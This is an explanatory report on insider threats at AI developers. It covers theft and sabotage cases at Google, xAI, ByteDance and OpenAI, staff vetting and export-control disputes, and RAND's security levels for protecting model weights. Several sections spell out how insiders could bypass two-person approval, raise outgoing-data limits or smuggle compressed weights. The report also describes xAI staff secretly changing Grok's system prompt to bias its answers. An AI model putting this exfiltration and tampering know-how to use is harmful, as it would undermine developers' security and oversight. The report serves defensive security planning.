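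Google noticed one of Ding's uploads in December 2023, more than 18 months after the first. He told the company's investigator that he had wanted evidence of his own work and did not intend to leave. He soon booked a one-way ticket to Beijing and resigned. According to the indictment, Google searched his past network activity only after learning that he had presented himself to investors as Zhisuan's chief executive, and then found the year of uploads. Google already had the records it needed, but nobody had reviewed them, much as with Teixeira's searches on the classified network. Much of the material concerned systems close to Ding's own work, so tighter permissions might have reduced what he took without preventing the theft.

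In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. A Justice Department official said he had "abused his privileged access", according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026). In August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, left the theft convictions in place but overturned the espionage ones, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He ruled that the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit.

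On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison. This was above the standard range of zero to six months, but light compared with the rewards of founding a successful AI company. Ding was appealing when the State Department imposed sanctions on his business network in October, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The sanctions list included five Chinese entities (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

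Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, says it caught a similar theft much sooner. Xuechen Li joined xAI in 2024 and helped train its chatbot, Grok. The company sued him for breach of contract and misappropriation of trade secrets, among other claims (*Complaint*, 2025). Reuters' *Musk's xAI wins early order blocking engineer from sharing tech with OpenAI* (2025) reports that xAI alleged he took the secrets in July 2025, after accepting a job at OpenAI and selling $7 million of xAI stock. xAI says it discovered the copying about two weeks later in a review of security logs, when Li had already resigned, and that he then admitted taking files and hiding what he had done.

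If that account is right, the monitoring was far faster than Google's but still too slow to stop the transfer. A large stock sale is ordinary in itself, but it could have prompted a closer look at what he was copying.

The court could only limit the damage. In its *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), the US District Court for the Northern District of California found enough evidence for a temporary order, which requires much less than a verdict. According to the law firm DDG, Li had to surrender his devices and accounts for examination, and could not do generative AI work for OpenAI or another competitor until xAI confirmed that its information had been deleted. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reported that his lawyer was worried about self-incrimination in a possible criminal case. There appears to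 have been no verdict against Li as of December 2026.

In a separate suit, xAI accused OpenAI of encouraging the theft. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026) reports that a judge dismissed the suit in February 2026 and again in June because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to take anything. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) adds that, in the judge's view, asking a new recruit about past work does not amount to encouraging theft. The judge did not rule on what Li himself did.

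### Tampering at ByteDance and xAI

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, announced in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern in August for "maliciously interfering" with the training of AI models in a research project. The intern worked on a team that develops advertising technology and could run code on computers shared with colleagues. People posting anonymously online claimed that he had altered shared code so that other people's training runs failed, and had attended the meetings where they tried to find the fault. ByteDance did not confirm those details. It called reports of losses in the tens of millions of dollars greatly exaggerated and said that its commercial products were unaffected. It later sued the former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. No judgment appears to be public, so the accusation still rests on the company's own account.

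The length of the delay is also uncertain, though the anonymous accounts describe failures over weeks or months. A delay that long would not be surprising, because training runs often fail for innocent reasons and engineers look first for a bug. An assessor who lists privileged insiders by rank would probably leave out an intern, but this one would belong on the list if he could change code that other people's experiments depended on. Requiring separate accounts for each project and a second person's approval for changes to shared code would have made such sabotage harder.

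The tampering at xAI was easier to see and involved Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before a user's question. In February 2025 users who asked Grok for its instructions found that it had been told to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee who had made the change without asking, and the company reversed it. Early on 14 May somebody changed the prompt again, and Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. The next day xAI said, without naming the person responsible, that the change broke its rules and that whoever made it had bypassed the usual review.

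Users noticed the May change within hours because Grok's answers were public and absurd. A subtler instruction, or a change to the training data, could have lasted much longer. A colleague was already supposed to review changes to the prompt, a form of two-person rule, but an employee could evidently get round it. Afterwards xAI promised to add technical checks to prevent unreviewed changes, set up a 24-hour monitoring team, and publish the prompts.

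The only evidence that these changes were unauthorised is xAI's own account, and a company embarrassed by its chatbot has an interest in blaming one employee. Review can also fail to prevent similar incidents even when nobody evades it. In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler after an update that xAI itself had deployed.

### The recording device at OpenAI

On about 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged in behind the television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The company concluded it had been there for about two days, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). World Journal's *涉竊聽OpenAI沙國籍前工程師 被大陪審團起訴*, a Chinese-language account, says the recorder turned up during a security check of the room.

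The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer on OpenAI's ChatGPT team, on 9 October. He had worked at the company since July 2025. A grand jury indicted him on one count of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison, and he has pleaded not guilty.

Prosecutors allege that Alfozan asked an internal productivity tool about the rooms where the company's leaders met. They also say someone used a chatbot account associated with his wife to ask how to capture audio and encrypt a memory card. OpenAI called the device "sophisticated", although it was based on a model that sells for $24, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026). Only executives and their assistants could book the room, and prosecutors say he had no authority to enter it.

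The booking restriction evidently did not keep him out. After finding the recorder, OpenAI installed a camera in the room, which filmed him there on 5 October, apparently looking behind the television. No camera had covered the room in September, though others had filmed him nearby. Security staff also opened a bag he had left in another room and found his wallet and a similar recorder, according to *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), in which the minor news site Bot Mutiny summarises a Justice Department release. If the allegations are true, physical inspection worked quickly, but a lock that opened only for authorised badges might have prevented the recording.

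Officials presented the arrest as a national security matter. Prosecutors opposed bail, citing Alfozan's frequent contact with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family who had tried to recruit him for an AI project. He had a one-way ticket to Riyadh, and his wife and baby flew out the day after his arrest on tickets that a Saudi military official had bought, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. His lawyer replied that Alfozan had an interview for US citizenship scheduled for November. The royal's job offer could be consistent with either spying for a government or wanting to start a business at home.

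In November prosecutors said they knew of nothing to show that Alfozan was a spy, was working for another country or had taken trade secrets. On 24 November Judge Alex Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a curfew, and said there was "no spy story" before the court at that point. At the same hearing a prosecutor said investigators had found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer and 540 recordings on one of his devices, including dozens of OpenAI meetings, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. This seems to conflict with the prosecutors' earlier statement on trade secrets, though having such material on his computer does not necessarily mean he stole it. His lawyer expects most of the government's concerns to prove "illusory".

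A recorder triggered by speech can make many short files in a day, so the number of recordings does not by itself show that the bugging began earlier than OpenAI thought. OpenAI's own examination recovered nothing from the memory card in the first device, and the company said in October that it had no indication of improper access to weights, source code or customer data. *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) gives the trial date as 20 January 2027, but the defence has since said it will seek a delay.

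### How open OpenAI's internal information was

Several former OpenAI employees told Reuters that the discovery did not surprise them. In an autumn 2026 report carried by NDTV, five people familiar with the company said that staff had raised security concerns with its leaders and board since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Some came to think that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

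They complained mainly that anyone who could open OpenAI's monorepo, the single store that held most of its code, could see the technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The code's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can now search it quickly. The company had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and on Slack, a workplace chat service. Three of them added that staff often modified internal tools, including the closed environments in which researchers test new models, and that nobody regularly checked those changes for security flaws.

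OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict access controls, and that the monorepo contains only part of its code and does not include the model weights. It said it now restricts access to sensitive work and regularly reviews its internal tools. According to one of Reuters' sources, a senior executive moved a quarter of the production engineers to security work in August 2026. The company said the discovery of the recorder was evidence that its security programme was working.

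The two accounts mostly agree about the facts. OpenAI does not dispute that staff with access to the monorepo could read about projects that were not theirs, but it denies that they could reach what mattered most. That is a good answer for the weights but a weaker one for research methods, because a rival who learns how a model was trained can try to build its own. The complaints come from unnamed people whose knowledge may be out of date, although two incidents support them. Both involved outsiders, who need to steal only one employee's account to read anything open to all employees. In 2023 a hacker broke in and took details of the GPT-4 model, and OpenAI said the hacker had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. In July 2026 three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI broke into several employees' ChatGPT accounts and from there reached internal systems, including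 the monorepo.

AI companies are this open partly because AI research grew out of universities, where people discuss their work freely, and companies want to attract such people and let them combine ideas. Separate permissions for each project also slow everyone down. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" when competition is so tense. Such competition makes least privilege harder for one company to adopt alone, because slowing down may leave it behind its rivals. Competition is a weaker excuse for leaving an executive meeting room open to unauthorised staff, because locking the room would not delay research.

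OpenAI is not the only company with the problem. In late October the start-up Cathedral Systems said it had broken into Anthropic's systems and reached Slack channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data included business contacts and basic user account records.

### What a commercial background check covers

Most private employers in the United States buy background checks from a specialist firm. The firm typically confirms an applicant's identity and right to work, verifies past jobs and degrees, and searches criminal records. Some employers add references, a credit report or a search of public social media posts. The applicant must consent in writing, and federal law requires the employer to show them the report before rejecting them because of it.

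Such a check leaves out much of what a clearance investigation covers. A private employer has no access to intelligence files, and a 1988 law bars most employers from giving applicants lie detector tests. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, also restricts credit checks, with exceptions that include jobs involving trade secrets. Few employers send investigators to question neighbours and former colleagues, and many never repeat the check after hiring.

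The published accounts give little reason to think that better checks before hiring would have stopped any of these people. Ding had worked for several technology companies before Google hired him, and the dealings that led to his conviction began three years later. Alfozan had degrees from MIT and Berkeley and had spent five years at Meta. A Saudi venture capital firm publicly listed him as a partner, a legitimate and common kind of sideline in Silicon Valley. An employer could have asked him about outside interests, but the partnership would have been a poor reason to reject him.

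Repeating the checks would have added little unless they also covered outside interests. Re-vetting might have revealed Ding's role at Zhisuan, because he was promoting the company to investors while working at Google. If Google had required staff to declare outside jobs and investments every year, and had compared their declarations with business registers and conference programmes, it might have discovered his role sooner than by searching criminal records. A dishonest employee could leave the form blank, but Google could then dismiss them for the false declaration without having to prove theft.

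### Clearance-style vetting and the June 2026 memorandum

Some people in the field want AI companies to vet staff more like intelligence agencies do. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, warned in an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. After leaving, he argued in the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the most advanced AI projects would eventually need government security clearances, extreme vetting and constant monitoring of staff. His case for such intrusive measures depends heavily on his forecast that the technology would decide the balance of military power.

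The US government made a milder offer in June 2026. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to build partnerships with willing AI companies to secure the most advanced models. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, the help offered includes "assisting with personnel vetting". The offer is voluntary and does not by itself make anyone's job depend on a clearance.

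Government agencies could help fill the largest gap in commercial background checks. They may know that an applicant has met an intelligence officer, or that a supposed investor is a front for a foreign state, which no background-check firm can find out. They also have experience judging foreign contacts, which a company's personnel department probably lacks.

Government help with vetting would also bring familiar problems. An agency may be unable to tell the company why it is worried about someone, leaving the company to act on a warning that neither it nor the employee can examine. AI staff would need a right of appeal, like the one laboratory workers have when the government refuses them access to select agents. The government would also have to find investigators despite its existing backlog, and keep re-vetting people after they are hired.

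Employees may reasonably worry about giving their private history to a government that could use it for other purposes. Researchers who criticise official AI policy might fear losing their access, whether or not anyone intended to punish them. A company could reduce these worries by limiting the checks to a few posts, announcing them before people apply, and keeping the results from managers who decide pay and promotion.

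### The export-control letter and the dispute over foreign staff

On 12 June, a week after the memorandum, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it would need a licence to give any foreign person, anywhere, access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The requirement could have kept foreign staff out of the work altogether, because US export controls cover the release of certain technology to a foreign person inside the country as well as shipments abroad.

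Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide. Its own foreign employees also lost access. The department lifted the controls on those two models on 30 June, after two weeks of negotiation, but it could impose similar controls on another model or company. The letter revived fears of a wider crackdown on foreign AI workers. The Information, a technology news site, reported that officials had earlier considered barring foreign staff at American AI companies from the most advanced models, and that objections from industry had kept the idea out of an executive order that month.

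Homeland Security News Wire's article argues that a model's answers can contain export-controlled technology, depending on what a user asks. An employee who tests whether an unreleased model can help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack might receive such information while doing their job. A company could therefore break export law through an ordinary safety test, even if the employee is loyal and nothing leaves the building.

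The article proposes a published framework for vetting foreign staff according to how sensitive their access is. The most sensitive roles would be those with access to powerful unreleased models, weights, source code and the procedures for testing dangerous abilities. Companies would know in advance what they had to do, whereas the June letter left Anthropic to choose between licensing its users and shutting the models down.

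### Vetting by role or by nationality

A company that vets by role checks people according to how much damage their job would let them do. An engineer who can copy the model weights or change a training run gets a thorough check, regardless of nationality, while a recruiter or a designer gets the ordinary one. The company can explain this rule to its staff and concentrate its money on fewer people. American nuclear plants already recheck people in sensitive jobs more often than other staff.

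The method depends on correctly identifying which roles are sensitive. Alfozan worked on a consumer product and had no authority to enter the room he allegedly bugged, so a scheme based on job titles might have given him the lightest check. If everyone with access to the code can read about most projects, nearly every engineer holds a sensitive role and the company saves little. It has to restrict access first, and model weights are the obvious place to start.

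People who favour restrictions by nationality point out that some governments can pressure their citizens abroad, for example through relatives at home. A foreign employee may also have somewhere to flee. Prosecutors in Alfozan's case noted that the United States has no extradition treaty with Saudi Arabia, and a Saudi employee of Twitter accused of helping Saudi officials left the United States before prosecutors could charge him. Assessors should take these differences in risk into account.

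Nationality is nevertheless a crude measure of them. Ahmad Abouammo, the other Twitter employee involved, was a US citizen, and a jury convicted him. Ames, Hanssen, Manning, Snowden and Teixeira were all Americans. If a foreign intelligence service's own nationals were barred from sensitive work, it would have more reason to recruit people who were still allowed in.

A ban on foreign persons might also have missed the two people whose cases did most to prompt the debate, because US export rules do not normally count lawful permanent residents as foreign persons. Alfozan became a permanent resident in 2020, five years before he joined OpenAI, and Ding in 2021, the year before his first upload. Officials could ban all non-citizens instead, but that would exclude many more people who have settled in the country.

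An example with invented numbers shows what each approach could achieve. Suppose that 1,000 people at a company can reach its most valuable secrets, and that 400 of them are foreign nationals. Suppose also that in any year 1 in 10,000 citizens turns hostile and that the rate among foreign nationals is three times as high. The company should then expect

600 × 0.0001 + 400 × 0.0003 = 0.18

hostile insiders a year, or about one every five and a half years. Barring all the foreign nationals would lower the figure to 0.06, at the cost of locking out 400 people of whom almost all are loyal. If the company instead limits access to the 50 people whose work requires it, in the same proportions, the figure falls to

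30 × 0.0001 + 20 × 0.0003 = 0.009,

or about one every 111 years. Barring the remaining 20 foreign nationals as well would save a further 0.006 a year. That is a real gain if the secret is valuable enough, but it is much smaller than the gain from limiting access, and it disappears if recruiters respond by approaching citizens. Nobody has measured whether foreign nationals at AI companies are more likely to turn hostile at all.

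The restriction would do a lot of harm because American AI depends heavily on people from abroad. MacroPolo, an American think tank, estimated that in 2022 about 38% of the leading AI researchers at US institutions had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned it in the United States. Researchers who lost access could take their knowledge to a competitor abroad, which is part of what the restriction was meant to prevent. Those who stayed might feel distrusted, which could give some of them a grievance.

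US law also limits employers' ability to exclude foreign staff. It generally forbids discrimination by national origin, and in hiring it protects citizens, refugees and many permanent residents from discrimination by citizenship status. There are exceptions where a law, regulation or government contract requires a restriction, so a company that excluded foreign staff on its own initiative would have a weaker legal defence than one following an official order.

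Security clearance investigators already assess foreign ties case by case. They ask every applicant, including those born in the United States, about relatives, property and contacts abroad, and consider whether a foreign government could use those ties to pressure the applicant. An AI company could do the same for its most sensitive roles, with government help when an answer needs checking. A citizen whose business partner works for a foreign ministry would then receive more scrutiny than a permanent resident with no remaining ties to their home country.

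## RAND's security levels: limiting staff access to model weights

An AI company that wants to restrict access before it vets anyone can find detailed advice in *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which describes how developers could stop thieves from copying their most capable models. The report covers only theft of the weights, not tampering of the kind that ByteDance alleged. Weights are easier to guard than many other secrets because they take up terabytes and few jobs require reading all of them. By contrast, a model's architecture, the structure that engineers fix before training, is small enough for an engineer to remember.

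### Five classes of attacker and five levels

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by skill and resources, from amateurs to the most capable states working on a top-priority operation. It lists 38 ways to get at model weights, from guessing passwords to seizing a data centre by military force, and estimates how likely each class is to succeed with each one. Five security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to the five classes. A system at SL3, for example, should stop attackers of the third class and anyone weaker. For each level, RAND describes the minimum measures a system would probably need to reach it.

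Insiders belong to the third class, along with criminal hacking groups, well-funded terrorists and industrial spies. RAND grouped them because defending against them costs about the same, although the measures only partly overlap. RAND explicitly leaves insiders out of the threat model for SL2, so a company that claims only SL2 is not promising to stop its own staff. RAND nevertheless calls insiders "one of the biggest risks for a system at this level".

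SL3 covers a disgruntled employee who acts alone. An employee recruited by a foreign intelligence service is part of that service's operation, so the attack would normally fall in the fourth or fifth class. A company could therefore meet SL3 and still be exposed to the kind of insider Martin and Mercer consider most dangerous.

### Recruiting, threatening and planting staff

Five of the 38 routes work mainly by influencing people. RAND estimates that amateurs and opportunistic professional hackers have at most a 20% chance of success with any of them, and that stronger attackers have a much higher chance.

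| Route | Criminal groups and similar attackers | Leading states, standard operation | Leading states, top priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribing or persuading an employee | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Threatening an employee | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
| Training someone to get hired | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |
| Gaining a hold over the company, for example by investing in it | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |
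| Persuading its leaders to grant access | 20–40% | 40–60% | Over 80% |

Recruiting an employee is easier than it sounds because recruiters can lie about who they are and what they want. If an employee thinks the company is too secretive, a recruiter might claim to be campaigning for openness. Recruiters can also ask for a small favour, such as copying one file, and then threaten to report the employee for doing it. A state that trains people to apply for sensitive jobs can have the same candidates apply to several companies, since employers look for similar qualifications.

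Insiders can also help with attacks that RAND classes as technical or physical. A cleaner can reach a server, and an employee may plug in a USB stick found in the car park. Some lawyers and system operators have emergency "break glass" access that bypasses the usual controls.

The percentages apply to an average technology company with only SL1 defences, facing the most capable attacker in each class. An attack counts as a success if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if several obstacles remain. The figures therefore do not mean that a criminal gang has a 60–80% chance of stealing a leading model by bribing someone.

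RAND interviewed 32 experts to produce the estimates, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies but only two specialists in insider threats. It showed the experts draft scores, asked for corrections and held workshops to debate them. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the routes, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. An unchallenged score may therefore mean that the experts agreed or that few of them knew enough to object. RAND calls the results a rough "center of mass" of opinion, not a mathematical average.

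The experts agreed that insiders were a serious danger, but their views on attack routes that involve people varied widely. They also disagreed more about state attackers than about weaker ones. The scores are more useful for deciding which routes need attention than for calculating the probability of a theft.

### What the levels require of staff

The main requirements for staff appear below. Each level also includes the measures from the levels before it.

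| Level | Who can reach the weights | Vetting and insider programmes | Approval by several people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Relevant groups of employees | Basic security training | No general rule |
| SL2 | Relevant employees, including the whole development team | Regular training and fake phishing emails | No general rule |
| SL3 | 100 people with limited output, 50 with direct access in isolation, 20 who can make copies | Background checks for all staff, screening every six months for sensitive access, an insider threat programme | Two people for changes to sensitive code, and several, including a senior executive, for a full copy |
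| SL4 | The same limits, with the weights on physically separate machines | Programmes like those for classified information and nuclear weapons, and occasional integrity tests | At least 24 hours to review code changes, and further approval before even two people can enter together |
| SL5 | Only through an isolated network or specialised hardware | Security equivalent to that for highly classified information, and personal protection for key staff | Nobody works on the system alone |

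One of the sharpest disputes among RAND's experts was over how many people should have access to model weights. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless the company cut access to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. If each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of turning hostile in a given year, as in the earlier illustration, a group of 100 has about a 1% chance a year of containing at least one hostile insider, and a group of 20 has a 0.2% chance. The cut is worth making if the other 80 can do their jobs without full access.

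Screening every six months is much more frequent than the three-year and five-year checks at American nuclear plants. RAND refers companies to CISA and the National Insider Threat Task Force for guidance on the wider insider programme. It also wants employees to report suspicious behaviour, and cites a Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking data. In almost 40% of the cases, other people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. The share was much higher in the study of computer saboteurs that Bunn and Sagan cite. The two studies are not directly comparable, but a company should not rely on employees to notice a colleague who is stealing data.

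At SL4, RAND recommends a personnel reliability programme for people with direct access to model weights, much like the one that biologists successfully resisted. RAND acknowledges that nobody knows how well integrity tests predict behaviour, though some appear to deter misconduct. False alarms would be easier to handle here than in a large agency because fewer people would be tested. In a group of 100, a test that wrongly flags 16% of innocent people would flag about 16, and a security team could investigate that many properly.

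### Fewer copies and a restricted interface

A company cannot guard copies of the weights that it has lost track of, so it should first bring its copies together. At SL2, researchers may still copy weights to other servers if the company prevents or searches for copies that break its rules. At SL3, the company keeps the copies in a few central places, and ordinary staff cannot make more. This stops an employee who comes across a forgotten copy, but not an administrator of the central store. According to *Security*, a talk on the FAR.AI website about protecting data centres and model weights, developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops, where most central controls would be useless.

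The company can then stop people from opening the files directly. RAND suggests three ways to do this at SL3:

- Researchers use functions that the security team has checked, such as one that accepts text and returns the model's answer.
- They run any code they like on a machine that releases very little data.
- They work freely on an isolated computer in a room that no storage device may enter or leave.

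The functions in the first arrangement need careful checking, because a researcher could obtain the whole model by repeatedly calling even a function that returns a single weight.

With a good interface, a researcher who works with the weights every day cannot simply upload them to a personal account, as Ding did with Google's files. The interface is less effective against the engineer who maintains it, who could release the weights with a small change to its code. It is also inconvenient because many existing research tools, including popular ones for debugging models and studying how they work inside, need full access to the weights. The company would have to adapt these tools or confine them to the isolated room.

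### Time limits and second approvers

At SL3, RAND recommends that nobody have standing access to the weights. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) describes a similar arrangement for the company's most important systems, in which an employee asks a colleague for time-limited access and gives a business reason. Someone who needs access twice a week for four hours each time has it for 8 of the week's 168 hours, or about 5%. An employee who changes jobs also loses access they no longer need. A malicious researcher with a genuine reason to ask can still copy the weights during an approved session unless the interface prevents it.

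A second approver is more useful against an insider acting alone. At SL3, two people must approve changes to sensitive code, and RAND stresses that there must be no way to bypass this approval. xAI said an employee bypassed a review like this to change Grok's instructions. The 24-hour wait at SL4 prevents an intruder who controls several employees' laptops from proposing a change and approving it overnight.

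Two employees who work together can still defeat the two-person rule, and so can one who hides a harmful line in a long, routine update that a colleague approves without reading. The administrator of the approval system may be able to switch it off, so changes to that system also need a second approver, preferably someone who does not report to the administrator.

### Limits on outgoing data

Because weights are large, a company can slow theft by limiting how fast data leaves its systems. If *S* is the size of the weights in bytes and *r* is the number of bytes that can leave each second, copying them takes *S* / *r* seconds.

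Limiting the speed of outgoing transfers gives security staff more time to notice a theft of the weights, though it doesn't detect the theft itself. If the weights take up one terabyte, copying them out takes about 2.8 hours at 100 megabytes a second and 11.6 days at 1 megabyte a second. If staff review outgoing traffic once a week, at least one review will fall during the slower transfer, but the chance that one falls during the faster transfer is only 1.7%.

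A network administrator who can raise the data transfer limit without approval could set it to 100 megabytes a second on Friday evening, copy the weights before midnight and change it back. The limit would then stop other staff but not the administrator, so the company should require a second person to approve the change. At SL4, RAND recommends enforcing the limit in hardware, for example with cables that can only carry data slowly, so that an insider would also have to get past the guards and replace the cable.

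A thief may not need the full terabyte. RAND warns that a model can still work well with each weight stored in only four bits, and that even part of a model may be dangerous. If the original uses 16 bits per weight, a four-bit copy is 250 gigabytes and would take 2.9 days to transfer at 1 megabyte a second. The chance that the weekly review happens during the transfer would then be only 41%. RAND advises companies setting the limit to assume that the useful size of the weights is at most a tenth of the file size.

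RAND's suggested limits are far stricter than 1 megabyte a second. One example for SL3 is 400 kilobytes an hour, and at that rate a terabyte would take about 285 years to leave. For a model of that size, though, two of RAND's other suggestions conflict: that less than 1% of the weights' size, or 10 gigabytes, should leave in a year, and that each approved researcher should have a quota of 1 gigabyte a month. One researcher who used the full quota would take out 12 gigabytes a year, and 50 researchers would take out 600. A company that adopted the personal quota without an overall limit would have much weaker protection against a group of colluding insiders or one insider who controlled many accounts.

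Some of the experts thought such limits would be extremely useful and easy to work with, while others thought they would fail and badly disrupt legitimate work. The objection is serious at SL4, where RAND suggests limiting everything that leaves a protected site in a year to a total of 5% of the weights' size. For a one-terabyte model, that is about 1,600 bytes a second, enough to serve only 16 users at a time if each receives an answer at 100 bytes a second. Larger models and additional sites would raise the total, but a popular chatbot would need a far looser limit. RAND accepts that setting the right figure needs more research.

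Limits on network traffic don't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk. RAND therefore recommends monthly searches for unauthorised devices at SL3 and a ban on phones, laptops and USB sticks near the weights at SL4.

### Logs and confidential computing

RAND recommends that companies log access to the weights from SL1 onwards. At SL2, the logs should be stored where nobody can edit them, and SL3 adds regular human review and software that flags unusual activity. Logs may deter an employee who wants to keep their job and avoid prison, but they are much less likely to stop someone who plans to flee the country, unless an alert arrives in time to interrupt the copying.

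A company can also plant a fake copy of the weights that no employee has a reason to open, with an alarm that goes off if anyone tries to read it. This could expose a curious or dishonest employee, but not the security staff who planted the copy. Many of the experts thought such traps were ineffective.

Encrypted weights normally have to be decrypted before a computer can use them, so an administrator who controls the machine may be able to read them from its memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. A protected part of the chip creates and keeps the key, decrypts the weights and runs only code that reviewers have approved. If this works, the machine's administrators and the cloud provider's staff see only encrypted data. The people who write and approve the code could still let the weights out, so their work needs independent review.

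In 2024, RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported confidential computing but considered it not yet ready for production. The available AI chips also lacked protection against physical attacks, so a technician with the right equipment might still have extracted the weights. Two years later, experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked adopting confidential computing fourth among the most important tasks in AI security, and developing a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. Such a module would run the model but have no function for releasing the weights, so even a chief executive could not get a copy from it.

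RAND recommends two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer should hold even if all the others fail. As at a nuclear plant, the layers are not independent if one person can switch off several of them. A company can check for this by giving outside testers an employee's credentials and asking them to try to steal the weights. RAND recommends this kind of test from SL3 up.

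### Research ideas that staff can remember

These controls offer little protection for research methods. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance. A rival who learned a few important methods could save years of work without copying any weights.

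Insights exist in code, documents, conversations and people's memories. A one-page description of a new training method might take up 3,000 bytes, which could be sent in under 30 seconds at the limit of 400 kilobytes an hour. An employee could also explain it in conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways for insights to leak, and the experts they consulted rated routes through people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. That differs from the 2024 scores for weights, probably because someone who overhears a useful idea needs no further access to take it.

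Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose compartmentalisation as the main defence, dividing information so that few people know the whole of a valuable method. Their five levels for insights build on those for weights. From the second level up, companies divide information, staff and systems increasingly strictly. The third adds formal classification of documents and an insider threat programme, and the highest two may include government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Compartmentalisation limits what a careless or malicious researcher can reveal, but the few people who need to know everything could still reveal all of it.

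Protecting insights also hinders research more than protecting weights does, because researchers improve their methods by discussing them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not recommend one level for every company, and they accept that a developer might reasonably choose SL4 for its weights but only SL2 for its insights. OpenAI defends its shared code store with similar reasoning.

### How far developers had got by 2026

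RAND (2024) said in a press release for its report that none of its priority measures was in wide use, although companies could introduce all of them within a year. The measures included authorising fewer people, making interfaces safer and running insider threat programmes. The evidence from 2026 is too general to show which security level any one company meets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that most leading developers "might already be implementing" the lower-level measures for insights, but this is a guess rather than the result of an inspection.

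Gekker and colleagues are less optimistic and write that the AI field has not yet adopted systematic, lasting security practices. Their judgement covers governments and ordinary businesses as well as AI developers, so some developers could be well ahead of the field as a whole. Three of the authors also work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers and could profit from the paper's recommendations. They disclose this, and RAND had independent reviewers check the paper for bias.

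Developers could not achieve SL5 in 2024, and RAND said that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. By 2026, SL5 had at least a first version of a detailed standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. Developers still have to build data centres that meet such a standard and find out how much research they can do inside them.

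## Anthropic's security policy: privileged staff excluded in 2025, addressed in 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the company's own voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its Claude models, whereas RAND's levels are outside advice. The policy's treatment of insiders has changed twice since 2024. Earlier versions set safeguards by "AI Safety Level" (ASL), with stricter levels for more capable models. ASL-3 was written for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its deployment standard restricts what users can get out of a model. Its security standard is meant to make Anthropic "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

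### The footnote that changed in May 2025

Version 2.0 of the policy, which took effect in October 2024, explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the security standard, according to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a web page listing the changes in each version. Anthropic did not commit to stopping an expert state spy on its staff, but the exclusion did not apply to an employee who stole the model weights out of greed or anger. The company also published non-binding plans for an insider threat programme and for exercises simulating an attack by an employee. Version 2.1, in March 2025, did not change the treatment of insiders.

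Version 2.2, which Anthropic called a minor revision, took effect on 14 May 2025. Its only change on insiders was to a footnote, which Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) quotes in full. The amended footnote puts all "sophisticated" and all state-compromised insiders out of scope. A sophisticated insider has persistent access to systems that process model weights, or can request time-limited access to them. Insiders with neither kind of access are "basic".

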